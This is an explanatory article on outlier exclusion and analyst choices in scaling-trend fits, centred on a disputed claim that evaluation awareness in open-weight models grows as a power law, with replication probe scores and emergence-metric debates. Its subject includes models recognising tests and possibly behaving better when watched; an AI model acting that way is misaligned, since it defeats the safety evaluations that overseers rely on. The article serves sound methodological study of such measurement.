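# Outlier exclusion and analyst choices in fitting scaling trends for risky AI capabilities

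## How a risk trend is fitted and where the analyst chooses

A scaling trend is a fitted relation between a measured property of AI models and their size, training compute or release date. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to set them. The best-known scaling trends describe how well language models predict text, and developers use them to plan an expensive training run from a series of cheap ones. Safety researchers have since fitted trends to properties that could make a model harder to oversee, such as the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, or the length of the tasks it completes without help. They mostly want a forecast. If the property has grown steadily with size so far, the curve gives an estimate for models not yet built.

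Such forecasts are now relevant to policy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. The point at which a trend reaches a limit therefore depends on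 what the analyst chose to measure.

### The arithmetic of a power law

Most published scaling trends are power laws. Of the 51 papers that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed, 45 quantified their trend in this form:

y = a·x^b

Here x might be model size in billions of parameters and y the measured property. The constant a is the value of y at x = 1, and the exponent b sets how fast y changes. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.25, a model of 1 billion parameters has y = 0.10, a model of 16 billion has 0.20 and a model of 256 billion has 0.40. Sixteen times the size doubles the property, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line with slope b:

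log y = log a + b·log x

Fitting this line to data is a log-log regression. Suppose four models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 on some measure of risk. Least squares, the usual method, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between it and the points. For these four points the slope is 0.18, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by about 1.5.

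R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line, and here it is 0.95. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study, if the assumptions behind the fit hold. For the slope in this example, it runs from 0.05 to 0.30. Extrapolation, which extends the line beyond the data, gives a score of 0.40 at 1,000 billion parameters, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.87. A line with an R-squared of 0.95 can therefore still give a forecast too wide to be of much use.

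### Why a risk trend is harder to fit than a loss curve

Training loss is the average penalty a model gets for predicting text badly; perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A team that studies loss usually trains its own models, so it can vary the size while holding the architecture, data and training recipe fixed, and can train more models when it needs more data points. Li and colleagues found that the papers that state their number of data points used from four to several hundred, though most used fewer than 50. The analyst still has many choices in this controlled setting, and only 28 of the 51 papers described how they fitted the curve, while 19 supplied their analysis code.

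Researchers who fit a risk trend mostly have to use the models that developers have released. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, fits its power law for evaluation awareness to 15 models. Developers train their models differently, so size is confounded with other differences between developers' models. If the largest models in a sample come from the developer with the most heavily filtered training data, no curve fitted to the sample can separate the effect of size from the effect of filtering.

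The scores are also noisier. A model that answers 60% of 400 test questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 65%, and that range can be as large as the difference in scores between neighbouring model sizes. Many scores also have a ceiling, whereas a power law with a positive exponent rises without limit. If the score in the worked example cannot exceed 0.5, the fitted line passes that ceiling at about 3.7 trillion parameters and predicts impossible scores for larger models.

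### From score to forecast

Fitting a risk trend begins with scoring each model. To measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, a researcher can use the model's answers or train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a probe gives two test prompts the values 0.9 and 0.6, and two ordinary prompts 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The analyst can then plot the AUROC itself, its distance from 0.5, or the share of prompts the probe classifies correctly, and the three curves may have different shapes.

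Next the analyst chooses which models to include, based on their developer, their size, and whether they are raw or tuned for chat. Some models will sit far from the rest, and there may be a sound reason to drop them, for example that the test questions had leaked into their training data. Removing data after seeing the results is called post hoc exclusion. Even when it is correct, it can change the curve a great deal.

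Several of the remaining models usually belong to one model family, a set of models of different sizes from one developer that share an architecture, training data and training recipe. Google's Gemma-3, for example, comes in sizes from 0.27 billion to 27 billion parameters. Any quirk of the shared recipe can show up at every size, so five Gemma models provide less information about AI models in general than five unrelated ones. The analyst has to choose whether the unit of analysis is the model or the family, so that each counts as one observation.

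The analyst also chooses the shape of the curve, and a power law is only one option. The four points in the worked example can also be fitted with a line on which the score, rather than its logarithm, rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in size. That line also has an R-squared of 0.95 on its own scale, but it predicts a score of 0.31 at 1,000 billion parameters, while the power law predicts 0.40. Cotra and Denain (2026) faced a similar choice in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post written with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation group METR. They fitted OpenAI's published perplexity figures for 13 models with a line that has one bend, in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity falls by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. A straight line has only one slope, so it could not have shown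 an acceleration. They also plotted an internal OpenAI model but did not use it in the fit.

The fitting method determines how much each prediction error counts. On logarithmic axes, predicting 0.10 for a model that scores 0.08 counts the same as predicting 0.25 for a model that scores 0.20, because the ratio is the same. On ordinary axes the second error is two and a half times as large, so high-scoring models influence the curve more. The analyst also chooses whether to weight every model equally, weight every model family equally, or give more weight to the models with the most precise scores.

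The analyst also chooses how to estimate uncertainty, including whether to account for the measurement error in each score. The textbook formula for a confidence interval treats all points as independent. An analyst who doubts that can repeat the fit many times on random draws of whole model families, which often gives a wider interval. Finally, the analyst decides how far to extend the line, with little to guide the choice. Li and colleagues report no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a scaling law remains accurate, and the laws in their survey come largely from controlled training runs.

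Even a few options for each of these choices allow many different fits. Three scores, two exclusion rules (keep every model, or drop one family whose results do not follow the trend in the others), four curves and three weightings give 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 fits, before the analyst has chosen a formula for the interval or how far ahead to forecast. Many of the 72 may nearly agree, since they share most of their data, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether they do.

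### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists met this problem well before anyone fitted trends to the risks of language models. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) traced it to "researcher degrees of freedom", the defensible choices in collecting and analysing data that researchers leave open until they can see the results. One example was the treatment of outliers. In roughly 30 articles from a single journal, the paper found that some researchers discarded reaction times above 1,000 milliseconds as too slow, some set the cut-off at 5,000 or at several points in between, and others discarded the slowest 2.5% or 10%. Any of these rules was easy to justify because none was necessarily wrong.

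To measure the harm such freedom does, they generated 15,000 samples of random numbers with no real effect and analysed each as a flexible researcher might. They counted a false positive whenever at least one of the analyses gave p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no effect exists, so a researcher who fixes one analysis in advance should get a false positive in 5% of such samples. The table lists their results beside loose counterparts in fitting a risk trend.

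| Freedom that the simulated researcher used | False positives at p < 0.05 | Loose counterpart in a risk trend |
|---|---|---|
| Test two outcome measures and their average | 9.5% | Try several scores |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Add models after a look at the first fit |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | Adjust for developer or release date |
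| Drop, or keep, one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% | Drop, or keep, one model family |
| Outcome measures and extra participants | 14.4% | |
| Outcome measures, extra participants and gender | 30.9% | |
| All four freedoms | 60.7% | |

No single freedom raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect in pure noise. Even with a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, using all four produces false positives in 21.5% of samples.

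Simmons and colleagues also tried this on real participants. In the short version of one experiment, students were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, after hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" than after hearing a control song (p = 0.040). Every number in the short version was true, but it omitted details that the full version disclosed. The researchers had also played a third song, asked several other survey questions, and checked the results after about every ten participants. Without an adjustment for the age of each student's father, p was 0.33. They attribute such results to ambiguity about the right decision combined with the wish for a finding, and explicitly not to malice.

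Their percentages apply to small two-group experiments, not to scaling fits, but the mechanism applies to both. An analyst who fits a trend reports a slope and a forecast rather than a yes or no, so flexibility can produce a slope that is too steep or an R-squared that is too high. The confidence interval does not account for this flexibility, because it is calculated as if the analyst would have made the same choices whatever the data looked like.

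### One analysis, many possible ones

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that choices which depend on the data can make a result misleading even if the analyst ran only one fit. They write T for the result of a test, y for the data and φ for the whole set of analysis choices, including which data to exclude. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing the data computes T(y; φ), while one who tries many versions and reports the best is fishing. A third case is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one analysis but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. Gelman and Loken think researchers commonly do this and reject the criticism because they hear it as a charge of fishing.

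Excluding a model family shows how this can happen in a risk trend. Suppose an analyst plots the scores of five families and sees that four rise with size and one does not. The analyst investigates the fifth and finds that its training data may have contained some of the test questions, then drops the family, gives the reason, and fits one curve. The analyst has been honest, and the reason may well be right. But if that family's scores had also risen with size, the analyst would probably never have checked its training data, and the same contamination would have stayed in the fit. Investigating only the families that break the trend makes trends look cleaner than they are.

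A p-value is by definition a statement about data that might have occurred, and so is the 95% in a confidence interval. Gelman and Loken therefore argue that interpreting a p-value requires considering analyses the researchers never ran. They concede that this sounds odd, and it can seem unfair to the researchers. They also say the problem would be small in a field with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Careful studies of training loss come fairly close to that, but risk trends fitted to fifteen public models with noisy scores do not, so forking paths deserve more attention in risk trends.

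The American Statistical Association warned that readers must know how many analyses a researcher conducted. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but added that readers would also need to know which analyses the researcher would have done with different data. An analyst could publish all 72 fits and readers still would not know this, unless a preregistration, a public record made before the results, had set out which models to drop and why.

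## An evaluation-awareness power law and the model family left out of it

In September 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and eight co-authors reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness rises with model size as a power law. They studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so developers could use a dependable curve to predict how quickly their safety tests lose value as models grow. But they excluded one model family, Alibaba's Qwen, from the study's fit because they considered its results anomalous. Other researchers tested the claim in two papers in June 2026, and enough scores are now public to estimate how much of it depended on leaving Qwen out.

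### From 203 questions to one score per model

Chaudhary and his co-authors took their method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The method starts with 203 short multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation. Each question comes with two answers, one that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. The researchers run each question through the model with each answer and record the activations at every layer, which is one of the model's successive processing steps. For each layer, they subtract the average activations for the ordinary-use answers from the average for the test answers, then scale the difference to a length of 1 to get the direction that serves as the probe.

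A real layer has hundreds or thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the test versions average (3, 1) and the ordinary versions average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and the probe is (1, 0). Its output depends only on the first activation.

The researchers then apply the probe to 400 different prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half of the prompts come from tests and half resemble ordinary use, for example a request for a lecture on project planning. For each prompt they measure how far the activations point in the probe's direction, and average this over all the tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. These averages give one AUROC per layer. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 AUROCs, and its score is the largest distance from guessing:

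y = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

The score runs from 0 to 0.5. It is a distance, so a probe that ranks the prompts backwards scores as high as one that ranks them correctly, because both separate the two kinds of prompt. Picking the best layer after seeing the results for all of them raises the score somewhat.

### The curve and the models behind it

The paper's main figure plots this score against model size, with a smoothed trend line through the points. The paper calls the relation a clear power law and says it enables "quantitative forecasting" for larger models. However, it reports no exponent, constant, R-squared or confidence interval, and it compares the power law with no other curve. A smoothed line need not follow any equation, and without an exponent and a constant, a reader cannot calculate the prediction for a model of 400 billion parameters. The score also cannot exceed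 0.5, so a rising power law must fail at large enough sizes. The figure supports only the weaker claim that larger models in the sample tended to score higher.

The number of models is also unclear. The paper reports 15 but names only 10 outside Qwen: five sizes of Google's Gemma-3, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, two of Meta's LLaMA-3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It also describes tests of several Qwen-2.5 models between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, so the other five may be Qwen models that were tested and then left out. In that case the curve is fitted to only 10 points, five of them from Gemma-3. Phi-3 and LLaMA-3.1 have two sizes each, and GPT-OSS has only one, so it cannot show a rise with size.

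The researchers sensibly used only instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained further to follow a user's requests, so that they did not mix raw and tuned models on one curve. They also ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, and found that the default template gave substantially higher scores than the two alternatives. Even a single model's score therefore depends on the prompt's format.

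### The reasons for dropping Qwen

In the methods section, the authors say they excluded Qwen for "anomalous awareness patterns concentrated in semantic layers", and they cite earlier reports of benchmark contamination (leaked test questions) in support. In the appendix, they add that the Qwen scores did not show the hypothesised rise with size, and that the best Qwen probes tended to sit in late layers, while the best probes for the other families sat in early to middle layers.

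The paper deserves credit for this appendix, which plots the Qwen scores, states plainly that the family did not follow the trend, and gives the reason for leaving it out. Many readers will have seen only the abstract, which reports the power law without mentioning the exclusion, but anyone who reads to the end can see the problem. The later tests might not have included Qwen if the paper had not mentioned it.

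The contamination reports give only limited support for excluding Qwen, because they concerned other benchmarks and none showed that SAD prompts had leaked into Qwen's training data. A leak could conceivably have flattened the curve. SAD's ordinary-looking prompts are also part of the published benchmark, so a model that had memorised the dataset might treat all 400 prompts as test material, and a probe would then be less able to separate the ordinary-looking ones from the rest. Larger models generally memorise more, so their scores would fall furthest. The paper does not propose this or any other mechanism, or check for a leak.

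They kept Gemma-3-27B despite a similar anomaly, but dropped every Qwen model. In their layer-by-layer analysis, Gemma-3-27B had a pattern unlike that of its own family or the other models. Its best probe was at layer 3, close to the best probe for Qwen-2.5-32B at layer 2, and they suggested that the two families might share a feature of architecture or training. If they had excluded models for odd layer patterns, they would have dropped both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-32B. To exclude models for suspected contamination, they would have needed evidence about SAD.

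Qwen was probably excluded post hoc. *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, a forum post by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues about the same project, includes an abstract that describes the work as still to be done and names Qwen and LLaMA as the families to be examined for a general trend. This does not make the exclusion wrong, but removing the family that differed most makes it much easier to find, as the researchers did, that differences between families were minor and that size mattered more than family.

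### Whether Qwen had memorised the test

Manek (2026), an independent researcher, checked the contamination argument in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He applied the same probe method to 11 models: six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. He pointed out that the contamination evidence used to justify the exclusion came from mathematics benchmarks, and ran two checks on the SAD prompts themselves.

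In one check for memorisation, Manek gave each model the first 60% of a SAD question and let it write the rest. He compared the result with the true ending using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. A model that had memorised the questions should reproduce their endings. Over 50 questions, the average score was between 0.118 and 0.158 for the Qwen models and between 0.114 and 0.142 for the others, so no model came close to reciting the benchmark. The difference between the two groups is within sampling error, given 50 questions and scores this variable.

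The other check used perplexity, which is lower for text that is familiar to the model. Manek divided each model's perplexity on 100 of the SAD prompts by its perplexity on 100 similar items from another part of the same benchmark. Familiarity with the test prompts should push the ratio below 1. All 11 ratios were above 1, ranging from 1.18 to 6.31.

The perplexity check is the less convincing of the two. Its threshold of 1 assumes that the two sets of prompts would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither, and ratios as high as 6 suggest that they are not. The Qwen ratios also fall from 2.05 for the smallest model to 1.18 for the largest, the lowest of any model tested, so the larger Qwen models could have some familiarity with the test prompts that the check misses. Manek acknowledges that the comparison set partly overlaps with the test prompts, and that neither check can detect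 broader exposure to writing about AI evaluation. Still, the checks provide no evidence of simple memorisation, and the original paper had offered none for this benchmark.

### Probe scores that do not rise with size

Manek found no steady rise with model size in any of the three families. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer's AUROC was 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.791 at 1.5 billion, 0.792 at 3 billion, 0.690 at 7 billion, 0.754 at 14 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Llama 3.2, it fell from 0.873 at 1 billion, the highest score in any family, to 0.694 at 3 billion.

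An AUROC of 0.75, measured on 200 prompts of each kind, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.70 to 0.80. Some of the ups and downs in the Qwen scores could therefore be noise, although the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 probably is not. A power law fitted to the distances of the six Qwen scores from 0.5 has an exponent of −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.15. An exponent of 0.15 would mean that the distance grows by a factor of 1.4 with each tenfold increase in model size. The six models therefore show no trend, but a slow rise remains possible. The fall in the Gemma 2 scores is much larger than sampling error, though it comes from only three models.

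The Qwen result agrees with the original appendix, which had also found no rise. Manek found the best probe for the 32-billion-parameter model at layer 2 of 64, a relative depth of 0.031, which is the same layer that Chaudhary and his co-authors had reported. The original Qwen measurements were evidently sound, and the dispute is about whether they should have been included when fitting the curve.

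Manek's main finding is that the best probe was close to the last layer in the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models, but close to the first in the 14-billion and 32-billion models. The best probes for the two smaller Gemma 2 models were also late, at 0.885 and 0.976 of the way through the layers, while the best for the largest was earlier, at 0.304. Because late peaks also occur outside Qwen, there is less reason to call its layer pattern anomalous. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise the context of a prompt from the start, but cautions that a probe shows only where information can be read, not where the model uses it.

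He also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from real use. Accuracy in Gemma 2 fell with size, from 77% to 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The three larger Qwen models scored between 59% and 62%, compared with 48% to 56% for the three smaller ones, even though the larger models' probe scores were no higher.

Manek's criticism that the original study typically had one or two model sizes per family is too broad. This is true of Phi-3, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-OSS, but Gemma-3 had five.

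### Size and training in 37 models

In the larger of the two tests, scores do rise with model size, but the slope is shallow and the measure is different. For *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open-weight models from seven families 500 chat transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the models' answers rather than their activations. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators in an earlier study.

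The AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 0.13 across the tested range of 0.5 billion to 32 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 compared with the raw version of the same model, with the largest gain in Gemma 2 9B. Tuning a single model can therefore raise the AUROC as much as going from the smallest size to the largest. Switching on a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking first, made no reliable difference.

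The original curve was fitted only to tuned models, so it does not follow from this that the curve mixed the effects of training and size. But the effect of tuning shows how far a difference in training recipe can move the result.

Nayan and colleagues also ran the probe method on a subset of the same SAD prompts, and these results bear more directly on the power law. Their appendix lists the highest AUROC across layers for 36 model variants of up to 14 billion parameters. A straight line fitted to those scores has a slope of −0.01 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. Restricting the fit to tuned models leaves the slope at about zero. The benefit of instruction tuning also disappears, with seven of the 11 Gemma, Llama and Qwen2 models that have both a raw and a tuned version scoring lower on the probe after tuning. Across models, the probe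 scores and the answer-based scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.11. The rise of 0.07 is therefore not a test of the original power law.

### What the tests refute

Neither June paper repeated the original experiment on the original 10 models. Manek used an older generation of Gemma and a newer one of Llama, and Nayan and colleagues based their headline result on the models' answers. But their appendix covers four of the original models, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, a September paper by Navraj Singh and Chaudhary (2026), covers several more. It lists probe scores for every layer of six models from Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama-3. The table shows these scores alongside those from the June papers, using the tuned versions from Nayan and colleagues.

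| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Highest AUROC at each size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the original curve** | | | |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.61, 0.75, 0.79 | Singh and Chaudhary |
| Phi-3 | Mini (about 4), Medium (14) | 0.70, 0.73 | Singh and Chaudhary |
| **Not on the original curve** | | | |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 | Manek |
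| Gemma 2 | 2, 9 | 0.687, 0.707 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 | Manek |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.860, 0.696 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Qwen2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7 | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 | Nayan and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 | Manek |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 | Nayan and colleagues |

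The original data points hold up fairly well where they have been remeasured. Gemma 3 rises from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters in both sets of scores, and the two teams found the same best layers for the larger models, layer 13 in the 4-billion model and layer 16 in the 12-billion one. The distances from 0.5 for all six models in Singh and Chaudhary fit a power law with an exponent of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.48, R-squared 0.86). Someone who looked only at these families would have good reason to believe in the trend.

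The exponent is sensitive to a single value, though. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, has a distance of 0.12 in that data, but Nayan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.680 for it, which implies a distance of at least 0.18. Replacing the 0.12 lowers the exponent from 0.31 to 0.17.

No family outside the original curve with three or more sizes has a score that increases steadily with model size, and Llama 3.2's score falls sharply in both sets of measurements. Fitting a power law to Manek's 11 models gives an exponent of −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.02. The two samples of open-weight models were scored with nearly the same method but give trends of opposite sign.

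The failure of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 to follow the curve matters more for the original claim than the argument over Qwen does. Even if contamination justified excluding every Qwen model, these two families would still contradict the statement that the law "holds consistently across different model families and training paradigms", and the original paper raised no contamination concern about either. The results do support a narrower claim, that tuned Gemma 3 models score higher with size up to 12 billion parameters and that Phi-3 models probably do too. Even the Gemma 3 trend depends on tuning, since the raw versions scored 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696 in the tests by Nayan and colleagues.

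The new scores also call for caution, because the two June papers disagree about Gemma 2 even though both followed the method of Nguyen and colleagues. Manek found a drop of almost 0.10 between the 2-billion and 9-billion models, while Nayan and colleagues found a small rise in the tuned versions and a larger one in the raw versions. The same 2-billion model scored 0.756 in one paper and 0.687 in the other, a gap as large as many of the differences between sizes. Until somebody explains that gap, the falling trend in Gemma 2 is less secure than three widely spaced numbers make it look.

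The June papers also report the highest AUROC rather than the largest distance from 0.5, and the two can differ. For Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC of any layer is 0.73, a distance of 0.23. Several other layers have an AUROC of 0.22, a distance of 0.28, so the original method would give this model a higher score. Manek explains that the direction of the ranking has no fixed meaning, because the researcher builds the probe from activations at a single answer token and then averages over whole prompts. Some of his models could score higher by the original method if one of their layers ranked the prompts strongly backwards.

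Finally, the new probe scores only cover models up to 32 billion parameters. They omit LLaMA-3.1-70B, the largest model on the original curve, as well as Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and the smallest Gemma 3. A forecast for larger models depends most on the results for the largest models tested, and nobody has yet published an independent check of those. Someone with enough computing power could settle much of the question by running the original code on the original 10 models and every size of Qwen 2.5, and publishing every layer's score.

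### How the claim has fared since

The closest the original authors have come to a reply is the September paper by Singh and Chaudhary. They repeat that evaluation awareness scales predictably with size and cite the 2025 paper for it, but they cite neither of the June tests. They again study Gemma, Phi and Llama models without Qwen. Their new claim is that the way models recognise tests also changes with size. They asked six models to explain how they had recognised a test, and had another model sort the explanations. In the three models below 5 billion parameters, at least 90% of the explanations cited the format of the task or artificial-looking details. The share was 66% in Gemma 3 12B and 60% in Phi-3 Medium, which more often reasoned about the purpose of the prompt or recalled a known benchmark. If that is right, the same probe score may reflect different abilities in a small model and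 a larger one, which would make a single curve through both harder to interpret.

Other writers still treat the power law as an established result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) cites the apparent growth with size as a reason to expect that the problem will not recede. The LessWrong forum review *where we are on evaluation awareness* concludes from the power law that the problem will probably get worse as models grow. That conclusion may well be true, and there is other evidence that recent frontier models notice when someone is testing them. But the probe scores are weak evidence for it, because whether they rise with model size at all depends on which model families the analyst includes.

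## How the choice of score makes a trend smooth, sudden or reversed

The argument over Qwen was about which models to include when fitting a curve. Before fitting one, an analyst also has to choose how to score each model, and two reasonable scores computed from the same answers can give trends of different shapes.

Suppose the answer to a task is 20 tokens long, and an exact-match score gives credit only if all 20 are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds with probability p^20. A rise in p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the exact-match score from 0.12 to 0.82. A rise from 0.50 to 0.80 is more than three times as large, but lifts the score only from about one in a million to 0.01. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the models learned nothing for a long time and then suddenly mastered the task.

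*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) combined this arithmetic with a power law for loss. If the loss per token is a·x^b, with b negative, then p = exp(−a·x^b), and the exact-match score on L tokens is about exp(−L·a·x^b). In the table's example, L = 20 and the loss starts at 0.4 and halves with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters, in billions | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Exact match on 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
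|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.0003 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Suppose an analyst has results for only the three smallest models. A straight line fitted to their exact-match scores against the logarithm of size predicts 0.25 for the largest model in the table, but the true value is 0.61. A power law fitted to the same three scores is worse, because it already predicts a success rate above 1 for the fourth model. But a power law fitted to the number of wrong tokens predicts 0.55 for the largest model, close to the true value of 0.49.

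A small test can also hide a model's ability. On 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero on exact match, so the analyst could not tell it from a model with no ability. Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that real errors are not independent. If a model's mistakes cluster on a few hard questions, it gets more of the other answers entirely right, and the exact-match curve bends less sharply than in the table.

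### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the dispute. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed. If abilities emerge this way, a trend fitted to small models cannot predict a dangerous ability in a large one.

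Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring caused the sudden jumps. On six tasks, they found that the models' loss on the correct answer improved at sizes where accuracy was still near chance. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer does not have many parts that must all be right.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. Suppose a question has two options, and three successively larger models give the right one probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. Their usual grades are 0, 0 and 1, because only the third model gives the right option a probability above 0.5. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between the right option's probability and 1, improves with each model, from 0.81 to 0.36 to 0.16.

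They tested this by asking four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved steadily instead. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

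They also counted which metrics had produced the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence, and two of them, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the cases in a hand-labelled list. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since a widely used metric will account for many cases of any pattern. They got better evidence by re-scoring tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump. When they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

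Researchers have also produced a jump deliberately by changing the score. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper is more careful than its title. It says that some claimed abilities appear to be artefacts of the analysis, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities. It also raises the problem of multiple comparisons: with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, some combination is likely to show a jump by chance. (These numbers multiply to about 88,000 combinations, though the paper gives about a million.)

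### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain when the score changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted their results on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of model size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

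Du and colleagues re-scored the two exam benchmarks, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, with the probability given to the right answer and with the Brier score. The loss threshold remained under both scores. The Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but this can happen without any knowledge of the answers. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75, while one that is certain of a wrong answer gets 2. A model can therefore improve from 2 to 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly, and Du and colleagues found that the scores were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The same effect could explain part of the smooth improvement in LaMDA, so a smoothly improving score does not prove that an ability is growing smoothly.

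Their result also has limits. They did not re-score the mathematics benchmarks, which score multi-step problems by exact match. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer, so nobody can use it to predict when another developer's models will pass the threshold.

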